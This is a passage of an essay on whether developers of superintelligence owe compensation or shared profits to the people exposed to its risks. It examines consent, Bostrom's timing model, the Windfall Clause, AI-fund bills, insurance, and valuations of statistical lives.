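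The institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults at the same time, in which 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. In a Gallup survey earlier that year, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if this slowed development. The institute has a cause to promote, and it is easy to favour caution in a survey when respondents give up nothing by doing so. We cannot tell from either result whether people would change their minds for a share of the windfall. But the polls do suggest that developers cannot claim to have public buy-in already.

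A vote would have more authority than a poll, but only over the people entitled to take part. Wolfenschiessen shared the decision about its nuclear waste project with the surrounding canton of Nidwalden, whose voters rejected it in 1995 and again in 2002. For superintelligence, the equivalent of the canton is the whole world. A vote in Congress could authorise an American company to endanger Americans, but the girl in Azerbaijan has no representative there. Even within a country, a majority cannot authorise everything. If 60% of a town voted to play Russian roulette with the whole population, the other 40% would have a good complaint, even if they were all paid. A treaty with wide support would come closer to authorising a global risk, though many of the governments that signed it would not be democracies.

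Necessity can license acts that nobody has agreed to, as it did for the crew of the Reynolds, who faced an immediate danger they had not caused and had no safer way out. A developer would have a similar excuse if only superintelligence could deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. Developers more often argue that a less careful rival would otherwise build superintelligence first. But each company can say this about the others, and acting on it keeps the race going. A company that joined only to make the race safer has a better excuse, though it would have to show that its presence reduces the danger by more than its competition adds to it.

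Even if the gamble benefits the people exposed to it, as Bostrom argued in 2026 that it may, that benefit does not amount to their permission. A surgeon may not operate on a conscious patient who has not agreed, however good the odds, but she may operate on an unconscious one in an emergency, because she cannot ask him and he will die if she waits. Humanity is somewhere between these two patients, because nobody can ask every person, but governments and voters can answer for many of them and have time to do so.

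### A veto for everyone

Developers can reply that if a risk needs everyone's consent, any one of eight billion people could stop it, and by the same rule one nervous farmer could have stopped the railways. In *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*, the philosopher David Sobel discusses a version of this paralysis problem in which strict ownership of one's own body would forbid anyone to light a fire unless everyone the smoke might reach agreed. He notes that Railton pressed the problem and that Nozick changed his view to deal with it. Railton's two criticisms leave defenders of rights in a difficult position, because strict rights forbid campfires and rights that anyone may override for a fee protect people very little.

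Protection should increase with the danger. If a little smoke irritates someone's skin, a small payment, or none, is enough. A rule that required permission only for a serious chance of killing everyone would have allowed vaccines, electricity and the railways without it. The rule would still need a definition of "serious". Forbidding any chance would be absurd, because a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing eight billion people amounts to less than a hundredth of one expected death. The threshold might depend on the level of risk that no sum of money would persuade an ordinary person to accept.

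Above that threshold, the veto objection is still a good argument against requiring unanimity, because one unreasonable person could block a project that everyone else wanted, or demand a billion dollars to stand aside, like an owner holding out over the park. It is a much weaker argument against requiring public authorisation, which gives the veto to the public as a whole instead of to each person. But a vote would also expose some people to the danger against their will, so anyone who accepts a vote as a licence can no longer claim that only individual consent will do. They can still hold that no developer may license the gamble for itself, however much it offers to pay.

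The cancer patient whose complaint troubled the contractualists might ask for her own veto over a ban on superintelligence. Most defenders of rights would refuse, because a ban leaves her with a disease she already has, whereas building superintelligence exposes healthy people to a new danger. She may still lose years of life while she waits. A ban that ends once developers can show that the technology is safe enough is easier to justify to her than a permanent one.

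## The case that no special payment is owed

The cancer patient stands to gain much more from superintelligence than she stands to lose. If most people are in a similar position, a developer improves their prospects by going ahead, and it's hard to see what the developer should compensate them for. Opponents of special payment also argue that innovators already give away most of the value they create, that claims on profits discourage investment, and that taxes already deal with the risks we all impose on one another.

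### A gamble that may favour the people exposed

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people now alive could rationally accept a high risk of extinction. He points out that they are not safe without superintelligence, because about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette.

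His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without it. With it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If the risk of extinction is *x*, launching gives people an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%.

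The result depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If AI added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%. It would also vary with age. Someone with 10 years left would gain on average at any risk below 67%, compared with 25% for the girl in Azerbaijan.

Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose the risk starts at 25%, Amodei's upper figure, and falls by a tenth each year. Bostrom's formula gives an optimal wait of about 2.8 years, by which time the risk would be about 19%. Waiting another year would cut the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die of other causes in the meantime. If the risk started at 10%, it would be optimal under the formula to launch at once. More cautious people would wait longer, and Bostrom accepts that few people would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or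 killed them immediately.

He leaves the question of who profits outside the paper's scope and says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. But someone else could use it to argue that no compensation is due. If the gamble already improves a person's prospects, fully compensating her for it requires no payment. This is a good argument that developers owe her nothing for exposing her to the risk, provided the benefits reach her.

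Bostrom also posted *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the online forum LessWrong, where one reader asked why we should assume that everyone gets a longer life. If the treatment reached only 1% of people and the risk of extinction were 10%, average life expectancy would still rise from 40 years to about 48, but the other 99% would have risked their lives for nothing. Competition might make the treatment cheap enough for everyone, as it has with many old drugs. If it didn't, somebody would have to pay for the girl's treatment, and that would be benefit-sharing.

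Other readers objected that Bostrom's model leaves out fates worse than death. Whoever controlled a powerful AI might keep many people in servitude with no way to escape. Suppose a year of servitude is as bad as an ordinary year is good, and people would live equally long in servitude or free. A 10% chance of this outcome would lower the break-even risk of extinction from 97% to 77%. If AI added only 20 years of life, the same chance would lower the break-even risk from 33% to 13%. Servitude could easily be worse than this, which would lower both figures further.

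The model also counts only people alive today. Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse this stance all things considered. Others who are hopeful about AI accept much less risk. The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would tolerate a 2% chance of extinction, partly because AI might save us from other dangers.

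Häggström's main complaint is about consent. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers first. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom says "not a word about consent". He argues that developers need the agreement of a solid majority of the world's people.

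Consent matters even when the odds are good. If a stranger bet your savings without your consent, at excellent odds, you would have a complaint even if he won, and most people would say he owed you the winnings as well as the savings. A developer that risks people's lives has a somewhat stronger case for keeping its profits, because it doesn't use those lives to make them the way the stranger used your money.

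### Value that developers do not keep

Even people who live no longer may gain from cheaper and better products. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus 2004) estimated how much of the value of new technology American innovators kept between 1948 and 2001, counting only profits above the normal reward for investing money and taking risks. If innovators kept most of the value, profit margins should rise sharply when productivity grows faster, but Nordhaus found only a weak link. He estimated that innovators kept 5% to 10% of the gains at first, and assumed that competition then eroded their share by 20% a year. Over time they kept about 2.2%, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*. If an AI company kept that share and made $1 trillion above a normal return, everyone else would gain about $44 trillion.

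Early evidence on AI supports the same conclusion. For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American adults how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. The average answer rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. Across 115 million users, the March figure comes to $172 billion a year in benefits beyond what users pay. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate of $97 billion for 2024, when four leading companies earned about $7 billion in American revenue from generative AI.

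These benefits are very uneven. In 2026, half the users surveyed would have given up chatbots for a month for about $11.40 or less. The survey doesn't include the girl in Azerbaijan. Nordhaus's average may also be a poor guide to how much value a company would keep if it won the race to superintelligence. He notes that drug companies seem to keep a substantial part of the value of their products, while farmers keep little of theirs. Bostrom and colleagues add that AI which replaces workers could greatly increase the share of income that goes to owners of capital.

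Still, if developers keep only a small part of the value they create, charging them for all the harm they risk could stop useful projects. Bostrom and colleagues concede this in the footnote to their Risk Compensation Principle. They warn that making innovators bear the cost of harmful spillovers, without rewarding them for helpful ones, could produce worse incentives than ignoring both. Two invented projects show how:

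| | Drug-design system | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's profit before any charge | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Benefits to other people | $60 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected harm to other people | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Net value to everyone | $50 billion | −$5 billion |
| Developer's profit after paying for harm | −$10 billion | −$10 billion |

Without a charge, developers build both systems, for a net gain of $45 billion. If they must pay for the expected harm, they build neither, and the world loses that gain. If they also receive credit for the benefits to others, they build only the drug-design system, which is the best result.

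Governments already give innovators some credit through patents, research grants and tax breaks, and could give more. The footnote's warning also applies much more strongly to charges for harm than to shares of profit. If the drug developer had to share 10% of its profit, it would keep $9 billion and still build the system. But the chatbot developer would also go ahead, so sharing profits would not stop the harmful project.

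Benefits to some people also do not cancel a debt to others. A surgeon who has saved hundreds of lives must still pay for the bicycle she runs over on her way home. If the drug developer deserves a reward for helping patients, patients or taxpayers should provide it, and the people its system injures should still receive compensation.

### What investors need

Critics of the Windfall Clause, a proposed pledge by AI firms to give away part of any windfall, worry that it would discourage investment. In their example, a moderately risky project earns 20% before tax. A corporate tax of about 25% takes 5 percentage points, and the clause takes half of the pre-tax profit, or another 10 points. That leaves investors with 5%, which is probably too little for anyone to fund the project.

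The calculation is correct if the company pays both charges on its full profit before tax. If it could deduct the donation from its taxable profit, investors would keep 7.5%. The more important assumption is that the company gives away half of its entire profit. The clause's highest rate is 50%, which applies only to profits in the top band. A company that invested $100 billion and earned 20% would make $20 billion a year. If the pledge started at profits of $1 trillion a year, the company would owe nothing, and its investors would keep 15% after tax.

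Defenders of benefit-sharing can add that a windfall is by definition far more than investors needed, but investors have to decide before they know whether the company will succeed. Suppose a start-up needs $10 billion and has a 0.6% chance of making $2 trillion in total, and otherwise loses everything. The average payoff is $12 billion, so the investment looks worthwhile. If the start-up had pledged to give away half of anything above $1 trillion, the average payoff would fall to $9 billion, and investors who cared only about averages would refuse. At a 1% chance of success, the pledge would reduce the average payoff from $20 billion to $15 billion, and they would still invest. The pledge therefore deters investment mainly where investors are relying on a very large but very unlikely payoff.

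The critics also cite the economists Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd, whose models imply that the best long-run tax on capital is zero. Taxing the return on savings discourages investment year after year, which eventually makes workers poorer too. But this argument concerns the ordinary return on savings. Profits above that return, like those Nordhaus measured, are a better target because a government could in principle take part of them without discouraging investment. In practice, it would struggle to tell how much of a winner's profit was a fair reward for the risk of losing.

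A company that signed the pledge alone might also lose investors to a rival that hadn't, which could help a less public-spirited company win the race. A law covering every company would reduce this problem, at least within one country.

If AI is as dangerous as Amodei thinks, a little less investment in it might be welcome. The critics reply that high profits don't themselves endanger anyone, so charging for them is a clumsy way to make AI safer. The clause's defenders compare it to a petrol tax that pays for road repairs, which is useful even though petrol use is only a rough measure of the damage a vehicle does to the road. The comparison is weak because heavier vehicles, which do more damage, usually burn more fuel, whereas a careless AI developer need not make more money than a careful one.

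### Risks that everyone imposes

Häggström observes that even crossing a street has some tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, since wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to the First World War. Nobody could pay everyone else for such risks. Instead, we tolerate one another's risks, and our taxes pay for hospitals, courts and benefits that help people who are harmed. AI companies pay taxes too, so a special payment for risk may seem to charge them twice.

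The revenue could be large. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) gives a very preliminary estimate that AI could reduce American federal deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035, or roughly $120 per American per year. It also forecasts that AI will raise GDP by only 1.5% by 2035. A windfall would bring in much more. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, a company with $1 trillion in taxable profit would owe $210 billion.

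Public services can also help people liability law would miss. A laid-off insurance clerk can claim unemployment benefit without proving that AI took her job, and the government can pay her even if the AI's developer has gone bankrupt. For harms like hers, which resemble losses from ordinary competition, taxes and public services may well be the best form of compensation.

But a tax on profits, like a fixed share of them, doesn't depend on how dangerous a business is. A bakery chain with the same taxable profit as an AI developer owes the same tax, even though it imposes no risk of human extinction, so the developer's tax can hardly count as compensation for that risk.

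Fletcher's test also requires the risks to be mutual, and they are not. Häggström puts the chance that one street crossing leads to global catastrophe above 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>, which he thinks nobody need worry about. The girl in Azerbaijan may impose risks of that kind on Anthropic's staff, but Amodei's lower estimate of the risk from AI is 10%. Only the risks from businesses' everyday use of AI tools come close to being mutual.

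National taxes also leave out most of the people at risk. The $210 billion would go to the US Treasury, and Congress would decide how to spend it. Azerbaijan could tax whatever the company earned there, but that might be very little. Bostrom himself remarked in his replies on LessWrong that voters and governments care relatively little about people in other countries. An American who thinks the company has paid too little can vote for a higher tax or better benefits, but the girl would have to rely on American generosity.

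## Whether payments from profits reach people when they are harmed

An American who can vote for a higher tax on AI profits is better placed than the girl in Azerbaijan, but the money may come at the wrong time for her too. A share of profits pays out when AI succeeds commercially, while many of the losses occur when it fails. The table shows four possible futures for an American insurance clerk, with invented probabilities.

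| What happens | Probability | Does a share of profits pay her? |
|---|---|---|
| A company earns a windfall and AI does her no harm | 60% | Yes |
| A company earns a windfall but AI harms her | 25% | Yes |
| AI harms her and nobody earns a windfall | 10% | No |
| A catastrophe leaves nobody to pay or be paid | 5% | No |

AI has a 40% chance of harming the clerk. A share of profits pays her in outcomes that account for 25 of those 40 percentage points, but it pays her nothing in the worst case.

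She can easily lose her job to AI without anyone earning a windfall. If several companies sell equally good systems, competition may hold their profits down, as it did for most of the innovators Nordhaus studied. A company may also cause an accident and go bankrupt, or the whole industry may crash. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) compares today's spending with the railway mania of the 1840s and the dot-com boom, and warns that the public could bear some of the cost of a bust. If stronger competition moved 15 points from "windfall but harm" to "harm without a windfall", the share would pay in only 10 of the 40 points in which she is harmed.

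Most of the money would also come when she needed it least. A promise of $1,000 out of any windfall would pay her $850 on average, but $600 of that comes from the future in which AI does her no harm. For the same average cost, the company could pay her $3,400 if it earned a windfall and AI harmed her, and nothing otherwise. People who favour paying for exposure needn't object to paying an unharmed clerk, since she ran the risk too. But a dollar is worth more to her when she is out of work, so a payment that tends to come when she has work must be larger to compensate for the same risk.

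### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) is an early attempt to turn benefit-sharing into a contract. It proposes that AI companies sign a pledge before any of them has a serious prospect of earning a windfall. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of any profit between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of any profit between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that.

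In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, about $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion, and $464 billion on the remaining $2.3 trillion. The total is $488 billion, just under 10% of its profit.

O'Keefe and colleagues give four main reasons for the clause: unemployment, inequality, social stability and the example it would set for responsible companies. They mention risk only in their conclusion, where they say it is undesirable for a few firms to collect the windfall, partly because humanity at large "will have borne the risk".

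The clause would pay out in both futures with a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues want the money to benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to the damage AI does, so whoever distributed it could give more to a clerk who lost her job than to one who kept hers, which would be better than equal shares. But the clerk who lost her job would get nothing from the clause if profits stayed below the threshold. With world output at $120 trillion, a company could earn $100 billion a year by replacing clerks and owe nothing.

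The promise is also worth very little on the day a company signs it. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose the company has a 1% chance of reaching $5 trillion by 2060 and would then owe $488 billion a year forever. At a 10% annual discount rate, the promise costs the company about $649 million today, or roughly 8 cents for each of eight billion people.

### Holding a rich company to its promise

This low cost helps make the clause lawful. Directors of an American company must act in its interests, and courts judge a gift by what it was likely to cost when the directors agreed to it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was small. The options brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax when he exercised them in 2012 and 2013, but that didn't make them excessive pay in 2005.

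But once a company has earned the windfall, keeping the promise costs it $488 billion a year. If it thinks a court is only 50% likely to make it pay, and expects to spend $1 billion on lawyers, breaking the promise costs it $245 billion on average, so managers who care only about money will break it.

The law may not help the recipients much. An English court generally won't order a company to carry out a promise for which it received nothing in return. It may award damages instead, but only for losses that both sides could have foreseen as reasonably likely when they made the contract, and not for a chance it considers merely speculative. A company could exploit this by selling its technology, a year before the windfall, to a buyer that never signed the clause. The recipients would have to convince a judge that software with modest sales had been about to earn trillions, using evidence mostly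 held by the company. If the buyer had acted in good faith, the court wouldn't undo the sale.

Better drafting would help somewhat. The recipients could give the company something in return, which would make the promise a bargain. The contract could let a panel of experts estimate the lost windfall, though the company would want sceptics about AI on the panel. The contract could also promise a special class of shares instead of cash, because English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something unique than to pay money it owes.

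O'Keefe and colleagues admit that the clause alone probably cannot stop a company that deliberately flouts it. They still prefer it to a tax in two respects, since a few companies can sign a pledge without waiting for a political majority and the money can cross borders.

### Taking shares before anyone knows who wins

Sanders's U.S. Senate bill would take shares early rather than rely on a distant promise. Each company with more than $200 million a year in AI sales would have to issue new shares until the Treasury held half of the total, so a company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. This costs the company no cash but halves the existing shareholders' portion. This tax, paid in shares, would be due 90 days after the bill became law, long before anyone knew which companies would earn a windfall.

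The fund could then pay out 5% of its value each year. Sanders's office puts that value at $7 trillion, so the payout would be $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each American. The fund could not sell its shares, so Sanders expects the money to come from the companies' dividends, according to Roll Call. Other shareholders would own the other half of the companies and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year in all.

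Many AI firms have no profits to pay out, as Sanders has acknowledged. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Elon Musk's xAI had lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, although Anthropic was on course for its first profitable quarter. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders points out that if share prices fell, the companies would bear the losses and the federal government would not. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but the clerk's dividend would still shrink.

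In the table, the fund pays in the two windfall futures, as the Windfall Clause does, and it may also pay in the future where AI harms the clerk and nobody earns a windfall. The fund would own half of the chip and data-centre businesses as well as the developers, so she could receive a dividend from a profitable chipmaker even if the developer whose system replaced her had failed. In a general crash, though, all these shares would fall.

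Sanders's fund would also have votes, which might do more for the clerk's safety than the dividend. The commission running the fund would have to promote public safety and workers' welfare, among other goals. Its representatives on company boards could pursue those goals even when doing so went against the company's financial interests. They could make a catastrophe less likely by delaying a dangerous system, whereas a dividend would not reduce that risk.

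OpenAI's much smaller idea is to give the government shares for a fund that would pay citizens directly. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, first raised it in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported in July that the two sides were in "very preliminary" conversations about a 5% stake, and that OpenAI wanted other developers to give up similar stakes. Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would take part.

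Investors valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion, so a 5% stake would be worth about $42.5 billion, or $125 for each American. If a fund paid out 5% of that a year, each person would get about $6 a year. OpenAI says the stake is meant to give the public a share in AI's success, and doesn't present it as payment for risk.

Trump wants a stake for a similar reason, that it would make Americans rich, according to *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Vice President JD Vance has said Trump prefers shares to cash payouts. That preference matters to the clerk because cash would reach her whatever happened to AI profits. By July the White House had published no details, according to the Congressional Research Service. Axios reported that a deal with the developers would probably need an act of Congress, and that some investors thought OpenAI's offer was a publicity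 stunt.

A government that owns shares in AI companies also has a financial reason to regulate them lightly. When OpenAI offered its stake, the White House was still deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models. On 5 November, technology shares fell sharply, partly because investors feared the newly elected Congress would slow AI development, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). If Sanders's fund had existed, the prospect of stricter safety rules would have cost every American money that day.

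Ethan Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may themselves be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A government that owned part of a failing company would be under pressure to rescue it, and the public would then be insuring the company. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, though a later Congress could change that.

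### A tax that pays the people who lose

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a bill in September that fits the clerk's losses better. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) describes three new taxes that would finance the fund, on digital advertising, on the use of AI and on AI companies' "excess profits". The Treasury would start the fund with $30 billion, which the fund would repay over time. The bill would raise unemployment benefit to at least 75% of previous wages for 26 weeks.

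A clerk who had earned $1,000 a week would receive at least $19,500 over those weeks if she stayed out of work, compared with about $1,000 a year from Sanders's fund. She would get the money whether or not anyone earned a windfall, because companies would still owe the taxes on advertising and AI use in an unprofitable year. Kelly's bill would therefore cover job loss in both futures where AI harms the clerk but she survives. It would do little for someone whose health was damaged by a chatbot, and nothing in a catastrophe.

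By late September, neither Kelly's bill nor Sanders's had a co-sponsor. According to the Congressional Research Service, the companies or their shareholders could challenge Sanders's bill as unconstitutional. The plans for the new Congress that Democrats described to Reuters in November did not include profit-sharing. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition. But if Congress created a fund only after a crisis, the fund would have collected no money beforehand to pay the victims.

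Polls suggest that Americans are worried about AI, but they are weak evidence of what people want from these plans. In a Reuters poll published in October, most voters said the administration and Congress were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, and wanted new regulations. In a Gallup survey in August, 27% of respondents feared technology could soon make their jobs obsolete. Voters who want stricter rules may not want a government stake in OpenAI, and someone afraid of losing her job may prefer Kelly's benefits to Sanders's dividend.

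### When the company cannot pay

Shares are a poor form of compensation for accidents because shareholders are paid last when a company fails. A developer might have $60 billion in assets and owe $40 billion to lenders with first claim on them. If an accident involving one of its systems caused $200 billion of damage, only $20 billion would be left for the victims after the lenders were paid, or at most 10 cents for each dollar they lost. The public's shares would be worth nothing. Limited liability protects the shareholders' other property, so the victims could not recover the rest from the people who would have collected the profits.

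The clerk would do better with money that doesn't depend on the company's later success. The table compares a share of future profits with five alternatives.

| Arrangement | Windfall, no harm | Windfall, harm | Harm, no windfall | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of later profits | Pays | Pays | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |
| Cash now | She already has it | She already has it | She already has it | Of use only beforehand |
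| Shares now | She keeps or sells them | She keeps or sells them | Worth little unless she sold early | Of use only beforehand |
| Reserve or bond | Goes back to the company | Pays up to its size | Pays up to its size | Pays nothing |
| Compulsory insurance | No claim | Pays up to its limit | Pays up to its limit | Pays nothing |
| Spending on prevention | Little direct benefit | Makes harm less likely | Makes harm less likely | Makes catastrophe less likely |

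Paying people cash now is the simplest way to fix the bad timing, but most developers need their money for computers and staff. Immediate payments would also give everyone exposed the same amount, so a clerk who fell seriously ill might have received only a small cheque, which she had spent years before. Endörfer's callousness objection applies to her case as much as to Jeb's.

Shares solve the developer's cash problem, and they would work almost as well as cash if people could sell them. The clerk could sell hers at once and put the money into something that would hold its value if AI companies failed, though the price would fall if everybody sold at the same time. Sanders's fund wouldn't let her sell, because the government would own the shares and couldn't sell them either. Axios mentions Trump accounts as one possible place to hold OpenAI's shares. These are investment accounts for American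 children, who generally can't withdraw the money before they turn 18, so an adult clerk who lost her job next year couldn't use one.

With a bond, the company hands money to an independent trustee before it releases a system, and the trustee pays people the system injures. American coal companies must post bonds before they mine, so that there is money to restore the land if they go bankrupt. An AI developer's bond should be in cash or government debt, because its own shares would lose their value in the accident the bond was meant to cover. The main limit is size, since a start-up can't set aside $200 billion, and a law that required it to do so would in practice reserve advanced AI for the richest companies.

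Insurance lets the same money cover larger claims, because an insurer collects premiums from many companies and expects few of them to have an accident in the same year. That expectation is less reliable with AI, because thousands of businesses may use copies of the same model, and a single flaw can injure customers of all of them at once. Some insurers are already withdrawing coverage for AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI.

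These exclusions matter most to people harmed by small businesses. If a clinic's chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, the clinic's insurance may not cover the claim, and the clinic may be too poor to pay the patient itself. A law could forbid the exclusions, but an insurer that thought the risk too great could then refuse to sell the clinic a policy. Compulsory insurance can therefore cover many ordinary accidents if the law sets a limit that insurers will accept, but it can't cover a disaster that Anthropic has warned could exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry.

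Prevention includes testing systems, protecting them from theft and delaying their release until they are safe. A windfall would come too late to pay for most of this work, because a company that has earned one has already built the system. Investors or taxpayers have to fund the work beforehand, unless the promise to share a windfall can itself make developers more careful.

### How sharing could make the race safer

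In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) argue that such a promise can do this. They add the Windfall Clause to a 2016 mathematical model of an AI race. Each company in the model chooses how safe to make its system, and more safety means slower progress. The fastest company wins, and its level of safety is the probability that the world avoids disaster.

Suppose two companies each value winning at 100, a safe win by their rival at 50 and a disaster at 0. One has a lead of 20 points, and each extra percentage point of safety reduces speed by one point. In the model, the leader chooses a safety level of 40%, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

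The leader would like to raise its safety above 40%, but its rival would then overtake it. When the leader's safety is 40%, the rival can win only by cutting its own to just under 20%, which would make winning worth slightly less than 20. Letting the leader win is worth 40% of 50, or 20, so the rival has no reason to overtake. If the leader raised its safety to 60%, the rival could win with safety just under 40%. Winning would then be worth almost 40 and losing only 30, so the rival would overtake.

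In general, the leader's safety is *L* ÷ *e*, capped at 100%, where *L* is the lead (here 0.2) and *e* is how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster (here 0.5). A smaller *e* allows more safety, because a company that minds losing less is less willing to cut corners to win.

Now suppose both companies pledge to donate half the prize to good causes, and value each donated dollar at 80 cents. Winning is worth 90, with 50 from the half the winner keeps and 40 from the half it donates. Losing to a safe rival is worth 65, with 25 from the half the rival keeps and 40 from the donation. Losing is now worth 72% as much as winning, up from 50%. The leader can therefore raise its safety to 72% before its rival is tempted to overtake, which cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 28%. A pledge of about 65% would cut it to zero.

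In the formula, the pledge multiplies *e* by (1 − *t*) ÷ (1 − *td*), where *t* is the fraction pledged and *d* is how bad the companies think giving the prize away is, compared with a disaster. In the example, *t* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.2.

The companies also gain. Even after the leader gives away half the prize, its average result rises from 40 to about 65, because disaster is much less likely. Bova and colleagues find that companies usually have more to gain from joining when the race is more dangerous, for example because it has more competitors, and that they rarely want to leave the agreement once they learn who is ahead.

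These results depend on strong assumptions. Every competitor has to join, so one secret project or foreign rival could undo the agreement. The companies must also trust one another to pay, although Bova and colleagues accept that a company with a windfall might become powerful enough to disrupt the courts. In the model, a disaster leaves every company with nothing, but a developer that expected to survive an accident that killed other people would have less reason to be careful. Companies in the model also know how dangerous their systems are, whereas a real developer that wrongly thinks its system is safe sees no need to slow down.

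A pledge's effect on safety also depends on its size. Under the rates O'Keefe and colleagues proposed, a company with $5 trillion in profit would give away just under 10% of it. In the two-company example, a pledge of that size would raise safety only from 40% to about 43%.

For compensation, the most important assumption is that the companies care where the money goes. If they valued the donations at nothing, pledging half the prize would reduce the value of winning to 50 and of losing to 25. Losing would still be worth half as much as winning, so the leader's safety would stay at 40%. By this reasoning, Sanders's fund would not make the race safer simply by taking half of each company. It would have to use its votes, unless the people running the companies valued what the fund did with the money.

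Nobody has tested the model on real AI developers, so it shows only that sharing could reduce the danger under the right conditions. But for people who would die in a catastrophe, a lower chance of one may be the only benefit they could get from sharing, and they could get it without receiving a payment. If a fund that paid only Americans lowered the risk of extinction, the girl in Azerbaijan would be safer too.

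## How much money an imposed risk would call for

It is hard to judge whether a lower chance of catastrophe is worth more than a yearly dividend without measuring both in the same units. Economists do this with the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, expressed per life. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so their value of a statistical life is $10 million, even though none of them has put a price on their own life.

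Researchers estimate such figures by asking people what they would pay for a little more safety, or by looking at choices such as taking a dangerous job for higher wages. OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* combines about 2,400 estimates of both kinds and arrives at $8.5 million for the United States. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with values updated in March 2026, gives a higher figure of $14.2 million for transport policy, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

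The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values a statistical life at a round $10 million. At that value, a 1% risk of death calls for $100,000 in compensation per person, more than a year of American output per head (about $85,000). At the official figure of $14.2 million, it calls for $142,000.

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders expects his fund to pay each American a little over $1,000 a year. At a 5% discount rate, $1,000 a year forever is worth $20,000 today, which is the price of a 0.2% risk. For someone with 40 years to live, the dividend is worth about $17,000, which matches a 0.17% risk. OpenAI's proposed stake, worth about $125 for each American, would match a risk of 1 in 80,000. To match a 1% risk, the dividend would have to be $5,000 a year. For a 10% risk, Amodei's lower figure, it would have to be $50,000 a year,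 if the same arithmetic held for a risk that large.

### Paying to avoid a risk and being paid to bear it

If a factory endangers a neighbour, her willingness to pay is the most she would pay to be rid of the danger, and her willingness to accept is the least she would take to put up with it. Willingness to accept is usually larger. Rotteveel cites a meta-analysis by Tunçel and Hammitt in which it averaged 3.28 times willingness to pay across all kinds of goods, and 5.09 times for health and safety. A review of 13 papers on health care alone found a smaller average ratio, 1.73, and in some of the experiments people asked for less than they would have paid.

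If an American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk, these ratios suggest that she might want between $173,000 and about $500,000 to bear it. This estimate is rough at best, because the ratios come from much smaller stakes.

The sum a developer should use depends on whether it is entitled to put people at risk. If McCarthy is correct that people have a right not to be put at risk, the developer is taking something from the girl in Azerbaijan and owes her what she would accept for it. Her willingness to pay would be the correct measure only if the developer were entitled to endanger her and she had to pay it not to. She could never offer $100,000 for that, but this limit reflects her family's income far more than how much she wants to live.

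The value of a statistical life mixes two measures, because surveys usually ask what people would pay to reduce a risk, while wage studies record what workers accepted to take one. People who take dangerous jobs probably mind danger less than those who turn them down, so a figure based on their wages is likely to be too low for everyone else.

### Why the price rises faster than the risk

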